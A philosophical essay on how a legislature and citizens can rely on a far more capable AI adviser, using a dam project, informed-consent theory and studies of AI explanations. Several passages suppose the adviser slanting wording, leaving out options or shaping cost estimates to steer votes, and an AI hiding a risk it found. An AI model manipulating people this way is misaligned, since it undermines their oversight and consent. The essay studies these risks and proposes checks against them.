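Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, argues that Christiano has overlooked a whole class of experts, the "choice architects" who know how to influence people's choices by arranging the circumstances in which they choose, as the designer of a ballot paper does. One of Ivanković's examples, from the philosopher Jamie Kelly, is a legislator who wants to raise taxes by 2%. She can propose to "raise taxes by 2 percent over last year", or to "maintain the same rate of increase" as in the previous year. Kelly expects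 more people to support the second wording, because they like things to stay as they are. More education may not protect people much against framing.

The order in which issues are discussed also matters. Ivanković describes student occupations where everyone at meetings could speak for as long as they liked and had an equal vote. But the organizers had set the agenda beforehand, and often put the issues they thought important first, knowing that everyone would be exhausted by the end.

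An adviser can't avoid framing the options, since every question has some wording and every list has some order. Ivanković concludes that democracies should recognize choice architects as experts and have them reduce bias, for example by rewriting a slanted referendum question, while other experts watch them. He also wants citizens to discuss issues directly more often. In one study he cites, framing effects shrank when people heard competing frames and then talked about them. Christiano accepts much of the criticism. He grants that framing can "threaten the heart of democratic decision making", especially when people aren't paying close attention, and hopes that argument between opponents will limit the threat.

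An adviser that far outthinks people would probably be very good at removing bias from a question, and just as good at adding it. People can test for biased wording without knowing any engineering. The legislature could ask half of a random sample of residents about a 5% chance of failing and the other half about a 95% chance of holding. If 60% of the first group would leave but only 40% of the second, the wording is affecting their answers. The test can't reveal an option the adviser left out, though, and leaving out the design that spares the villages would influence the vote far more than any choice of words.

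### Choosing aims without knowing what they cost

Jason Brennan, who wants to keep uninformed voters from voting, doubts that they can choose aims any better than policies. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values-Only Voting?*, he compares the citizens in Christiano's proposal to a yacht owner who tells the captain where to go and can fire him. The owner may know nothing about sailing, but he can tell whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti. Voters often can't tell whether the party they elected has done its job. Brennan imagines that they elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles. The party may have failed, or it may have done better than anyone else could have in terrible conditions. Voters would need to know a lot of social science to tell which, and Christiano's proposal was supposed to spare them from learning it.

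Christiano can answer that rival experts would tell voters if the party had made a mistake. Brennan thinks that voters who could tell good experts from bad ones wouldn't have needed the proposal. His objection seems too strong, because voters can notice that nearly all economists condemn a policy more easily than they can design a good one. But Christiano's answer requires a community of economists who understand the policy.

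Brennan also doubts that people think clearly about values. Both he and Christiano have taught students who couldn't grasp the basic issues in political philosophy even with their grades at stake. This is weaker evidence than Brennan suggests, because a farmer might fail the exam and still know exactly what losing the farm would mean. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) also points out that groups who gain the vote tend to do better afterwards. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who argues that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 greatly improved the economic fortunes of Black Americans in the South. It also helped poor whites, many of whom had faced the same literacy tests and poll taxes. These voters seem to have known well enough what they wanted from government.

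Brennan's most serious objection is that people can't sensibly choose aims until they know how much of one they would have to give up to achieve another. Suppose the residents decide in January that no cemetery may be flooded. In February the adviser reports that a design sparing the cemetery would cost an extra 2 billion, and they reluctantly give the cemetery up. If the adviser had said 20 million, they would have kept it. Nobody can check the figure, so the adviser has in effect settled one of the residents' ends by what it told them about the means.

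The residents could protect themselves by setting an exchange rate between their aims instead of a fixed goal. They might agree, for example, to spare the cemetery if it costs less than 100 million, and keep that limit secret until the adviser has reported. The adviser then can't aim its estimate just above the limit, though it can still quote a huge cost. Christiano similarly says that citizens must decide how to trade their aims against each other. But most people find it hard to put a price on a grandmother's grave in the abstract, and they may later be ashamed of a limit that once seemed generous. They should be free to change the limit after hearing the adviser's estimate, as long as they remember that they couldn't check the estimate that changed their minds.

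### If the adviser is also wiser about ends

So far people have needed help with costs and facts, but have known what matters to them. An adviser might know even that better than they do. Ivanković mentions a Muslim patient who refuses an intravenous drip because he thinks it would break his fast, although under religious doctrine it wouldn't. Someone who corrects him leaves his values intact. He can look up the doctrine himself, and he will probably be grateful. An adviser could similarly do a lot of good by telling people that two of their aims conflict, or that a policy they like would hurt someone they care about.

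Moral deference is more controversial. Suppose a legislator votes to compensate tenants as well as landowners only because the adviser says justice requires it, and she has no idea why it does. Many philosophers think there is something wrong with this, although they wouldn't object if she took the adviser's word about concrete. As Lafont would point out, she can't give reasons to the landowners who will pay, or tell what else her vote commits her to.

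In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), Enoch defends moral deference by pointing to the people who would suffer from a mistake. If the adviser is more likely than the member to be right about the tenants, the member increases the risk of wronging them by insisting on her own judgment. Taking that risk with other people's homes just to think for herself would be rather self-indulgent.

This is a strong argument if the adviser is more likely to be right. But it is hard to imagine a track record that could show this, because no later event will settle what the tenants deserved. As Prijić-Samaržija explains Christiano's position, no test of moral competence is good enough, or widely enough accepted, to decide who should have more power. Christiano doesn't claim that everyone is equally wise, and people may still choose to follow the advice of someone they think understands justice better.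 But if the state officially gave some people's moral judgment more weight, it would appear to give their interests more weight too.

On this view, the member may ask the adviser about the tenants and even accept its answer, but the law shouldn't make that answer binding. The worry about interests can apply even to an AI system that has no land in the valley. The company that trained it has interests, and the people whose writing it learned from may not have included many tenants.

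The rule against official moral experts also doesn't prevent everyone from privately consulting the same one. If most citizens ask one adviser what justice requires and vote accordingly, the adviser's judgment decides the outcome even though citizens have equal votes. Christiano thinks people improve their understanding of justice partly through a contest of ideas, in which even bad ideas can be useful. That contest would mostly end if everyone got their ideas from the same adviser, and there might be nobody left to disagree when the adviser was wrong.

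Some questions about ends also have no correct answer apart from what people want. If the residents would rather have orchards than a lake, an adviser with far better judgment has nothing to correct. It might predict their preference before they voted, but only their preference would make the prediction right. Whether to compensate the tenants is a different kind of question, because the majority could want to pay them nothing and be wrong.

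A wiser adviser would therefore undermine one of Christiano's reasons for letting citizens choose the ends, which is that they understand values well enough from everyday life. His other reason would still hold, because it doesn't require citizens to be the best judges. People disagree about justice, and each of them has interests that others tend to overlook, so giving them an equal say treats them as equals in a way everyone can see. But anyone who defends their right to choose should admit that they may sometimes choose worse ends than the adviser would have.

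### Letting AI show the trade-offs

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a similar division of labour between AI systems and people in American government. He thinks AI could greatly improve routine decisions that apply fixed criteria, such as whether to grant a claim for disability benefits. For technical rules, such as air quality standards, it could make experts' reasoning easier for outsiders to examine. But some decisions involve trade-offs that reasonable people disagree about even when the science is settled, such as how to balance drug safety against patients' access to drugs. For these, he wants AI to clarify the choice, including who would gain or lose, and leave people to make it.

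Caputo warns that if an AI system settled such a question itself, it could be "values laundering", which means hiding a moral choice behind an algorithm's apparent neutrality. He notes that scholars have said the same about human scientific advisers. He proposes that the system tell legislators which assumptions a conclusion depends on, such as the value of a life, the baseline for comparison or the rate at which an agency discounts future harm. It would also tell them how the conclusion would change if they made different assumptions.

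The discount rate can decide whether a dam should have a larger spillway. Suppose the spillway would cost 100 million now and prevent 500 million of damage in a hundred years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that damage counts as about 26 million today, so the spillway isn't worth building. At 1% it counts as about 185 million, and the spillway is well worth building. An engineer could defend either rate, but choosing between them means deciding how much people owe to those who will live in the valley after them. A legislator who sees both results can take part in that choice without knowing how to design a spillway.

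Caputo would leave these choices to people because the choices need a democratic legitimacy that technical systems cannot supply, "no matter how capable". That reason would still hold if AI became good at ethics. But his proposal may be harder to apply than his categories suggest, because somebody has to notice that the discount rate is a moral question before anyone can ask the public about it.

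He also recognizes that an agency could turn a tool for explaining its proposals into propaganda by emphasizing benefits and playing down costs. He suggests the law should require agencies to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for them, and that independent reviewers could check whether the explanations are balanced.

Even a balanced explanation will leave things out if it is simple enough for the public. Christiano admits this about human experts, and says the most important loss is the detail people need to judge between theories. The adviser might give the legislature five designs for the dam, with the costs and risks of each in plain language. The members could then choose the design that best fits the residents' values without knowing why the adviser offered only those five.

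## What understanding adds to a correct answer

Suppose the adviser correctly recommends the second of its five designs. The members trust the adviser, with good reason, so they vote for that design, and the dam holds. It isn't obvious what they would have gained by also knowing why the design was best.

### Knowing that and understanding why

Most philosophers who write about understanding treat it as a different achievement from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that people can know it is raining by opening their eyes, yet know little about why or when it will stop. Understanding is usually harder to get and involves connections, such as the one between a jostled table and a spilled cup of coffee.

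The philosopher Alison Hills makes the difference more exact by listing what a person who understands can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives her six abilities. Suppose the spillway has to be forty metres wide because a narrower one couldn't carry the worst flood. A member who understands this can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why the spillway has to be that wide;
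2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude, from what she hears about the flood, that the spillway has to be about that wide;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar but changed case, such as a valley with half as much flood water;
5. give the right reason when she hears only the width;
6. give the right reason when she hears only the width in the changed case.

Hills thinks a person needs all six, though people can have each to a greater or lesser degree. Learning more facts isn't enough to gain them. A member could memorize the correct widths for three valleys, and the reason for each, and still not know what to say about a fourth.

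Some philosophers deny that understanding requires anything beyond knowledge. Paulina Sliwa holds that understanding why something is so is simply knowing why it is so. Christoph Kelp imagines a being that knows everything but never draws an inference, and thinks it would still understand everything. Even if Kelp is right, legislators don't know everything. A dam takes years to build, and in that time the flood forecast may change or a builder may find a fault in the rock, so an answer that was correct at the start can become wrong. Members who understood the reasons for the original answer would at least notice that they had to ask again.

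### How much of the reasoning a legislature needs

The members don't need all six abilities for every part of the plan. Lafont's point about what a decision commits people to implies that the members need the reasons for the choice of villages much more than the reason for the spillway's width.

In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) describes a selfish nutritionist who knows how undercooked chicken made his partner ill but doesn't see her illness as a reason to look after her. He understands why she is ill without understanding how her illness bears on what he should do. Dishaw is writing about moral understanding, but legislators face both kinds of question about the dam. An engineer can explain why the old dam has a 20% chance of failing, but the members mainly need to understand how that risk bears on whether to move 20,000 people.

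Dishaw also shows that someone can understand a good deal and still get the answer wrong. Anna, a journalist, must decide whether to tell her family that she is about to travel to a war zone. She weighs their worry against the wrongness of lying and concludes that she should lie. Dishaw stipulates that this is a mistake, but still credits her with a partial understanding of her situation. By the same reasoning, a legislature that weighed the right things and rejected a good dam would understand more about its decision than one that copied the right answer. But people living below the old dam would still be at risk, so understanding can't be the only thing that matters.

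An explanation short enough for a busy legislature will also contain some falsehoods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Catherine Elgin's example of a child who thinks that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape. Elgin thinks the child still has some grasp of evolution. Jonathan Kvanvig is stricter. He thinks a person can understand a subject despite false beliefs about minor points, but not about central ones. As the encyclopedia notes, it is difficult to say which beliefs are central.

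For a decision, a fairly natural test is that a belief is central if correcting it could change the vote. It does no harm if the members wrongly picture the spillway as a large drainpipe. But if the adviser simplifies by telling them that the rock is sound only under the chosen site, when it is also sound under a second, more expensive site, the adviser has hidden the choice they most needed to make.

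The members could therefore understand what the dam will do, and how that bears on what people want, without following the adviser's reasoning from the survey data to the design. They would still need some assurance about that reasoning, of the kind mathematicians now have.

### Proofs that nobody had understood

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Writing proofs this way used to be extremely slow. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard got a five-year grant of about £934,000 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, he planned only to reduce it to results known in the 1980s. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, recalls this project to show how much had changed by September 2026, when an AI system formalized the theorem.

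A month later the company Axiom finished a much longer job, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical objects that describe symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line every five seconds, forty hours a week, would take nearly thirty years.

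Nobody has to read the Lean proof to be confident in the result. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems and proved that theorem another way. Mathematicians who had read the published argument presumably thought they understood it.

People had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification, so the machine added certainty to proofs that at least some people understood. The Unique Games Conjecture is a clearer case of correctness without understanding. It implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. OpenAI released an AI proof of it in October 2026, with a Lean certificate, among 372 results. The next day,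 Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards this result for years. She told him that the proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", and that it had a lot of name-dropping and much that was unclear.

So computer scientists had excellent grounds for believing the conjecture but could not say why it was true. Those grounds were still very useful, because they had proved many theorems of the form "if the conjecture is true, then this problem is hard" and could now delete the "if". But a specialist who doesn't understand the proof can't easily tell whether the same idea would settle a neighbouring problem, which is roughly Hills's fourth ability. The backlog may also grow faster than people can read it. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic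 parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that in November Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

### Somebody still has to read the theorem

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but it can't check whether that statement is the one people care about. Four days after OpenAI's release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says more generally that AI-written Lean code is important evidence only after people have run certain tests on it.

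Lean would accept a proof of a useless theorem, such as "Every dam that is less than 50 metres tall and more than 60 metres tall will survive any flood", which is true only because no such dams exist. Nearly everyone would notice that contradiction, but they might well miss a definition thousands of lines further down under which a dam "survives" if it is still standing after a year.

Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof, though how much less varies. A schoolchild can follow the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The classification of finite simple groups also fits in a sentence, but a reader has to know what groups "of Lie type" and the 26 "sporadic groups" are. Careful reading also takes time that enthusiasts may not want to spend. Asher wants people to formalize all known mathematics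 now. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, like the idea but think that doing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

In public policy, a short statement of what a plan will achieve could play the part of the theorem. For the dam it might be:

- the spillway will carry 3,000 cubic metres of water a second without any going over the top of the dam;
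- no more than 20,000 people will have to move;
- every design that moves fewer than 15,000 people costs at least 2 billion more.

Every member of the legislature can read this and decide whether it is what they want. The third line is especially useful because it is about all the designs the adviser left out. No committee could check those designs one by one, but if they belong to a precisely defined family, a computer might be able to verify a proof that covers them all.

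If it did, the members could use the result in their own reasoning. They could tell the residents that sparing the villages would cost at least 2 billion more, and that the legislature decided not to spend it. The residents might be furious, but they would know the real reason and could argue about whether 2 billion was too much. The members still wouldn't understand why sparing the villages would cost that much. They would rely on a certificate that it would, much as mathematicians rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read.

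The comparison has limits. A proof about a dam covers only a model of the dam. Lean can't establish that the surveyors read their instruments correctly or that the next century's rain will resemble the last one's, so people would still need boreholes and rain gauges. The list of what the plan achieves also can't include "The plan treats the villages fairly" until people agree on what fairness requires, and then their definition would be what mattered. Somebody also has to write the statement to be proved. Subhash Khot formulated the Unique Games Conjecture long before any AI system proved it, so nobody could adjust the question to suit the answer. A legislature would lose that protection if it let the adviser write both the plan and the list.

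### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

A certificate makes it safer to rely on an answer without understanding it. Learning what the adviser knows would be better still, and some evidence from chess suggests that people can. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the system's internals for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

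In a given position, AlphaZero considers many possible continuations and picks one. To find the ideas behind its choices, Schut and colleagues first compared the activity in its network along the chosen continuation (z⁺) with the activity along worse ones (z⁻). They then looked for a simple vector v, with few non-zero entries, such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. They treated such a vector as a candidate concept because it picks out something that the chosen continuation has more of than the alternatives.

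Many candidates were useless or already familiar. To find the teachable ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new examples. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't represent those concepts consistently better than human games did.

The pupils were four current or former world champions. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody put the concepts into words for them.

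| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. This apparently pointless detour mattered because the pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king. This let White later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved.

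Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and four people is a very small sample. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves, though people at this level do that anyway. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions.

Still, the test was a good one because it used new positions, where memorizing AlphaZero's answers would not have helped. In Hills's terms, the grandmasters seem to have acquired some of the ability to draw the right conclusion when the case changes.

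The grandmasters may not have learned to explain the concepts. The researchers found it hard to describe them without oversimplifying, and admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for a given concept have in common. A chess player doesn't need an explanation, since a good move works whether or not anyone can justify it. But a legislator who had learned in the same way to recognize good dam sites would vote better than before and still be unable to tell residents why they had to lose their village. The grandmasters also already knew about as much chess as any human, and chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people can never learn what only an AI system knows now.

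### When explanations only produce agreement

Most people will learn from AI systems by reading explanations. A good explanation can give them real understanding, but a bad one can apparently still make them feel that they understand. The philosopher Carl Hempel warned that an explanation can resolve someone's puzzlement without being any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions conspiracy theorists, whose terrible explanations satisfy them completely. Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for real understanding.

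A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, suggests how large the problem can be. Nearly 800 people took part, from laypeople to family doctors, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Laypeople judged from pictures whether moles were cancerous, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Some got only an AI system's prediction and its confidence level. Others also got similar images, a heat map of the important regions, or a language model's explanation in plain English.

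Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than any other format, but lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. A wrong prediction without an explanation lowered accuracy by 14.6%. The explanations also tended to make people more confident in wrong answers. Zewe adds that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing, perhaps because there is less in them to disagree with.

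On average the laypeople still gained, because the AI was usually right. If the two figures are percentage points and the mix of cases doesn't matter, an AI with written explanations helps whenever it is right more than about 61% of the time (21.1 ÷ 34.5). Someone who only wants the right answer should welcome explained advice from a good system. But if the explanations had given the laypeople much understanding of moles, the laypeople should have been better at noticing when the AI was wrong, and they were worse.

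Doctors' accuracy, by contrast, held steady when the AI was wrong, even if its rationale was convincing. Overall, their accuracy rose by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did make the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were correct. The doctors and laypeople aren't strictly comparable, because the doctors had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses. However, medical students who did the same task as the doctors deferred to wrong advice more often, which suggests that clinical experience explains much of the doctors' resistance to it.

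Xu thinks this is because experts test an explanation against what they already know, while beginners use it to form an opinion. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* gives some support to the claim about experts. It reports that 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI system's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. The benefit was small and uneven: 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

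If Xu is right, the legislature's engineers, though experts on dams, have nothing to test the adviser's explanation against where its reasoning goes beyond what they know. On those points they may be closer to the laypeople than to the doctors. Experience didn't fully protect the doctors either. They deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before making up their own minds, especially when it came with a written explanation.

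Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that displaying reasoning is part of the problem. Many AI systems show users a series of steps, such as "first I identify the relevant variables", or a summary of them. These steps may not match the process that produced the answer, but they look like a person thinking, so users come to see the system as capable of reasoning. If users also believe it is cleverer than they are, they have what seems a good reason to let it judge for them. Lack and colleagues ran no experiment, but they cite research in which the mere presence of an explanation made people trust an AI system, even when the explanation's content was random.

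Their conclusion that people should be actively discouraged from asking AI systems for reasons goes too far. In Xu's study, laypeople lost 14.6% when the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, more than two-thirds of what they lost when it gave one. If the reasons were taken away, most of the deference would remain, and the residents of the valley would have nothing to dispute.

### Telling the two apart

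People who merely agree with an explanation often say the same things about it as people who understand it, and may feel equally sure. The difference appears when they have to apply the explanation to a different case. Schut and colleagues tested their grandmasters this way, and a legislature could do something similar.

Suppose the adviser has explained why it prefers the second design. The members make up twenty changed cases: the flood forecast falls by a third, land prices double, the rock under the upper site turns out to be sound. Using only the explanation, they write down whether the adviser would still recommend the second design in each case. Then they put the cases to a fresh copy of the adviser that hasn't seen the explanation. If each answer were a coin toss, they would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. (They should include plenty of cases where the answer ought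 to change, or they could score well by always answering yes.)

If they do badly, either they haven't understood the explanation or it wasn't what the recommendation depended on. Either way, they shouldn't offer it to the residents as the reason. If they do well, they know what the recommendation depends on, though the adviser could still be wrong about the dam. The exercise might also teach them something, since Zheng and Gentner (2026) note considerable evidence that people learn by explaining things to themselves.

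A committee can spend weeks on this, but a farmer whose house is below the new waterline may get one meeting and a form to sign. It is much less clear how much she has to understand before her signature counts as agreement.

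## What a person must understand to give consent

Medicine has the best-developed theory of how someone who knows less can authorize someone who knows more to act. A surgeon who cuts a person open without permission commits battery, however much good the operation does. If the patient consents, the same cut is treatment. The farmer's signature would similarly have to authorize the flooding of her house.

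Doctors haven't always thought they needed permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes Hippocratic advice to "conceal most things from the patient", and one of Plato's characters mocks doctors for educating sick people who only want to get well. The modern requirement owes a lot to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi medical experiments. On what is now the standard view, consent is valid, meaning that it really does give permission, if it has four elements:

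- competence: the person is able to make the decision, as an unconscious patient is not;
- disclosure: whoever asks for consent has told the person about the risks, the alternatives and other relevant facts;
- understanding: the person has grasped what they heard;
- voluntariness: nobody has forced or manipulated them into agreeing.

On this view, doctors disclose information so that patients will understand it, and a patient has to understand everything the doctor has to disclose, which can be a lot. One set of international guidelines for medical research lists 26 items that researchers must explain to every participant.

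Many participants understand much less. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, cite a study of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment being tested was already proven to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% weren't sure. Sixty-four percent didn't recognize that a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

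If the standard view is right, many of these patients never validly consented, and their doctors seriously wronged them. Yet the reaction has been muted, even among people who say they accept it. Millum and Bromwich describe an expert panel that agreed on what people must understand before they give samples to a biobank. A third of potential participants still hadn't understood all of it after a second explanation and another test. For each of several items, more than 30% of the panel were then unwilling to turn away people who hadn't understood it.

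### Why disclosure and understanding come apart

Millum and Bromwich think the panel's instinct was sound and the standard view is wrong. Suppose a drug has four risks, A, B, C and D. A researcher who knows only about A and B tells a participant about both and adds that there may be unknown risks. He agrees to take the drug. Now suppose she also knows about C but tells him the same thing. His consent seems valid only if she didn't know about C, even though he understands just as much in both cases. Her conduct can explain the difference, because by withholding C she controlled what he could consider.

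They conclude that disclosure is mainly meant to prevent this kind of illegitimate control. Whoever asks for consent must disclose a fact if they know it, have reason to think it is relevant to the decision, and judge that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. Even a doctor who hides a risk to spare a patient worry has taken the decision away from him if he would have refused had he known. Jargon can also hide a risk, so the doctor must use words she expects patients to understand.

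Understanding is a separate and much smaller requirement. A person who gives valid consent has to understand only:

1. that they are giving consent;
2. how to give it or refuse it;
3. what they are consenting to.

Someone who lacked any of these wouldn't be consenting to the proposal. If a patient mishears a request to draw blood as a question about the traffic, his "yes" doesn't permit anyone to draw his blood. Knowledge of the risks is not on the list, because people can agree to take an experimental drug whose risks nobody knows yet.

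According to Millum and Bromwich's *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), consent permits someone to do what would otherwise violate another person's rights. Both people have to understand what is being permitted. They must share an understanding of what their words cover, though they needn't picture the same thing. A patient who agrees to a needle in his arm has agreed to a medical needle, not a gramophone needle. Similarly, if the farmer and the ministry both take "resettlement" to mean a house with some land, her signature doesn't permit the ministry to put her in a city flat.

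Millum and Bromwich require people to understand surprisingly little. In one of their examples, Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer, joins an early trial of a vaccine after his doctor carefully explains the risks. A week later she asks if they worry him, and he says he is sure the vaccine is safe because she's a doctor. On their account, his consent can be valid even though he missed the point of the explanation. A legislator who was sure the dam was safe because the adviser had answered 300 questions correctly would be in much the same position.

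Millum and Bromwich accept that valid consent isn't always enough. Billy, another of their patients, stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant. He knows that surgeons will open his skull, so his consent may well be valid, but Millum and Bromwich agree that it would probably be wrong to operate. They argue that doctors also have a duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. This seems right, but for brain surgery, or the loss of 20,000 homes, that duty may matter as much as whether the consent is valid.

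### A treatment that no doctor can explain

Suppose an AI system recommends an unusual combination of drugs for a woman with kidney disease. In trials, patients who followed the system's recommendations did much better than patients who didn't. No doctor can explain why it chose this combination for her, but she decides to take the drugs.

On Millum and Bromwich's account, the patient's consent is valid if she knows that she is agreeing, that she can refuse, and what she will be swallowing. Her doctor doesn't know the reason for the choice, so hasn't hidden it from her. But the doctor knows that nobody can explain the recommendation, and has to tell her so because a patient might well want to know. A doctor who made up a plausible reason to reassure her would be controlling her decision, even if the tablets worked.

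Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would add that people can validly consent to something they understand poorly if they know how poorly they understand it. By that standard, the woman is better placed to consent than Miguel, who thinks he knows that the vaccine is safe. She might say that she has no idea why the tablets should help but would rather try them than wait for her kidneys to fail.

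Things are less clear if the AI system has identified a risk and left it out of its recommendation. The doctor has disclosed everything she knows, which doesn't include that risk. Millum and Bromwich discuss a careless researcher who has missed a risk reported in well-known journals. They say she has failed in her professional duty to keep up with her field but has not controlled the participant's decision, because she knows no more about the risk than he does.

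That is plausible when the missing fact is in a journal. It is less so when the fact is in the system that chose the drugs, because the patient is then in much the same position as the participant whose researcher hid risk C. It would be better to treat the person who asks for consent as knowing whatever the system has found. Doctors would then have to ask the system about risks before asking the patient for permission.

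### The dispute over opaque medical AI

Some writers on medical ethics think opaque AI undermines consent. According to *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (2026), consent "may be technically invalid" if even experts can't follow the reasoning behind a recommendation. *A dialectical lens for AI and medical humanities* (2026) claims that treatment plans from black-box systems turn informed consent into a formality.

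If consent required a full explanation of how a treatment works, many ordinary patients couldn't give it. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026) point out in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* that doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) add in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that doctors routinely treat "idiopathic" illnesses, whose cause is unknown, and nobody seems to think this invalidates the patients' consent. They reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

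One critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen points out that a doctor may not know how lithium works, but she knows which facts about a patient led her to prescribe it, and she can notice that the patient is very unlike the people in the trials. They answer that she can also compare the patient with the people in an AI system's training data. That works well for age or ethnicity, but she may not think of every difference that matters. One AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, then could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

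Allen and colleagues would judge AI systems by their tested risks instead of by whether people can interpret them. They multiply the probability of each harm by its severity and by how uncertain both estimates are, do the same for the benefits, and compare the results. The riskier the system, the more human supervision and clinical testing they require. If a system deals directly with patients, doctors should offer it as an option and can tell patients how much confidence the evidence supports. Patients may refuse it and have standard care, but they have no right to an explanation of how the system works.

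This is a sensible basis for the woman's decision about her tablets, because many other patients have followed the system's recommendations and researchers have measured how they did. It helps less with the dam, because nobody can first build the same dam in many other valleys and count how many hold. Under Allen and colleagues' method, that uncertainty would probably put the dam plan in the highest risk category, "experimental".

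Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, defends patients' right to an explanation and argues that it has to be one they can use. She imagines a radiologist whose AI system gives a spot on a patient's lung an 87% probability of being cancer. The patient asks why, and the radiologist can't tell her. The European Union's AI Act gives patients grounds to demand an explanation when a high-risk system has shaped a decision. EU data protection law also entitles people to information about the logic of fully automated decisions, but that rarely applies in medicine, because a doctor usually has the final say. As Ankolekar notes, the human oversight that is there to protect patients may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. Neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation would contain. She suggests that it could cover:

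- what the system recommends, and for which decision;
- how confident it is, and what that means in practice;
- its important limitations, such as worse results for some groups of people;
- the alternatives.

Hospitals could then test patients on these points after the appointment, which would be a much better check of their understanding than a signature.

None of the four points explains how the system arrived at 87%. A patient could learn all of them about a completely opaque system if people had tested it well. Ankolekar therefore disagrees with Allen and colleagues less than their positions suggest. She wants patients to know what is relevant to their own decision, and Millum and Bromwich would already require a doctor who had this information to disclose most of it.

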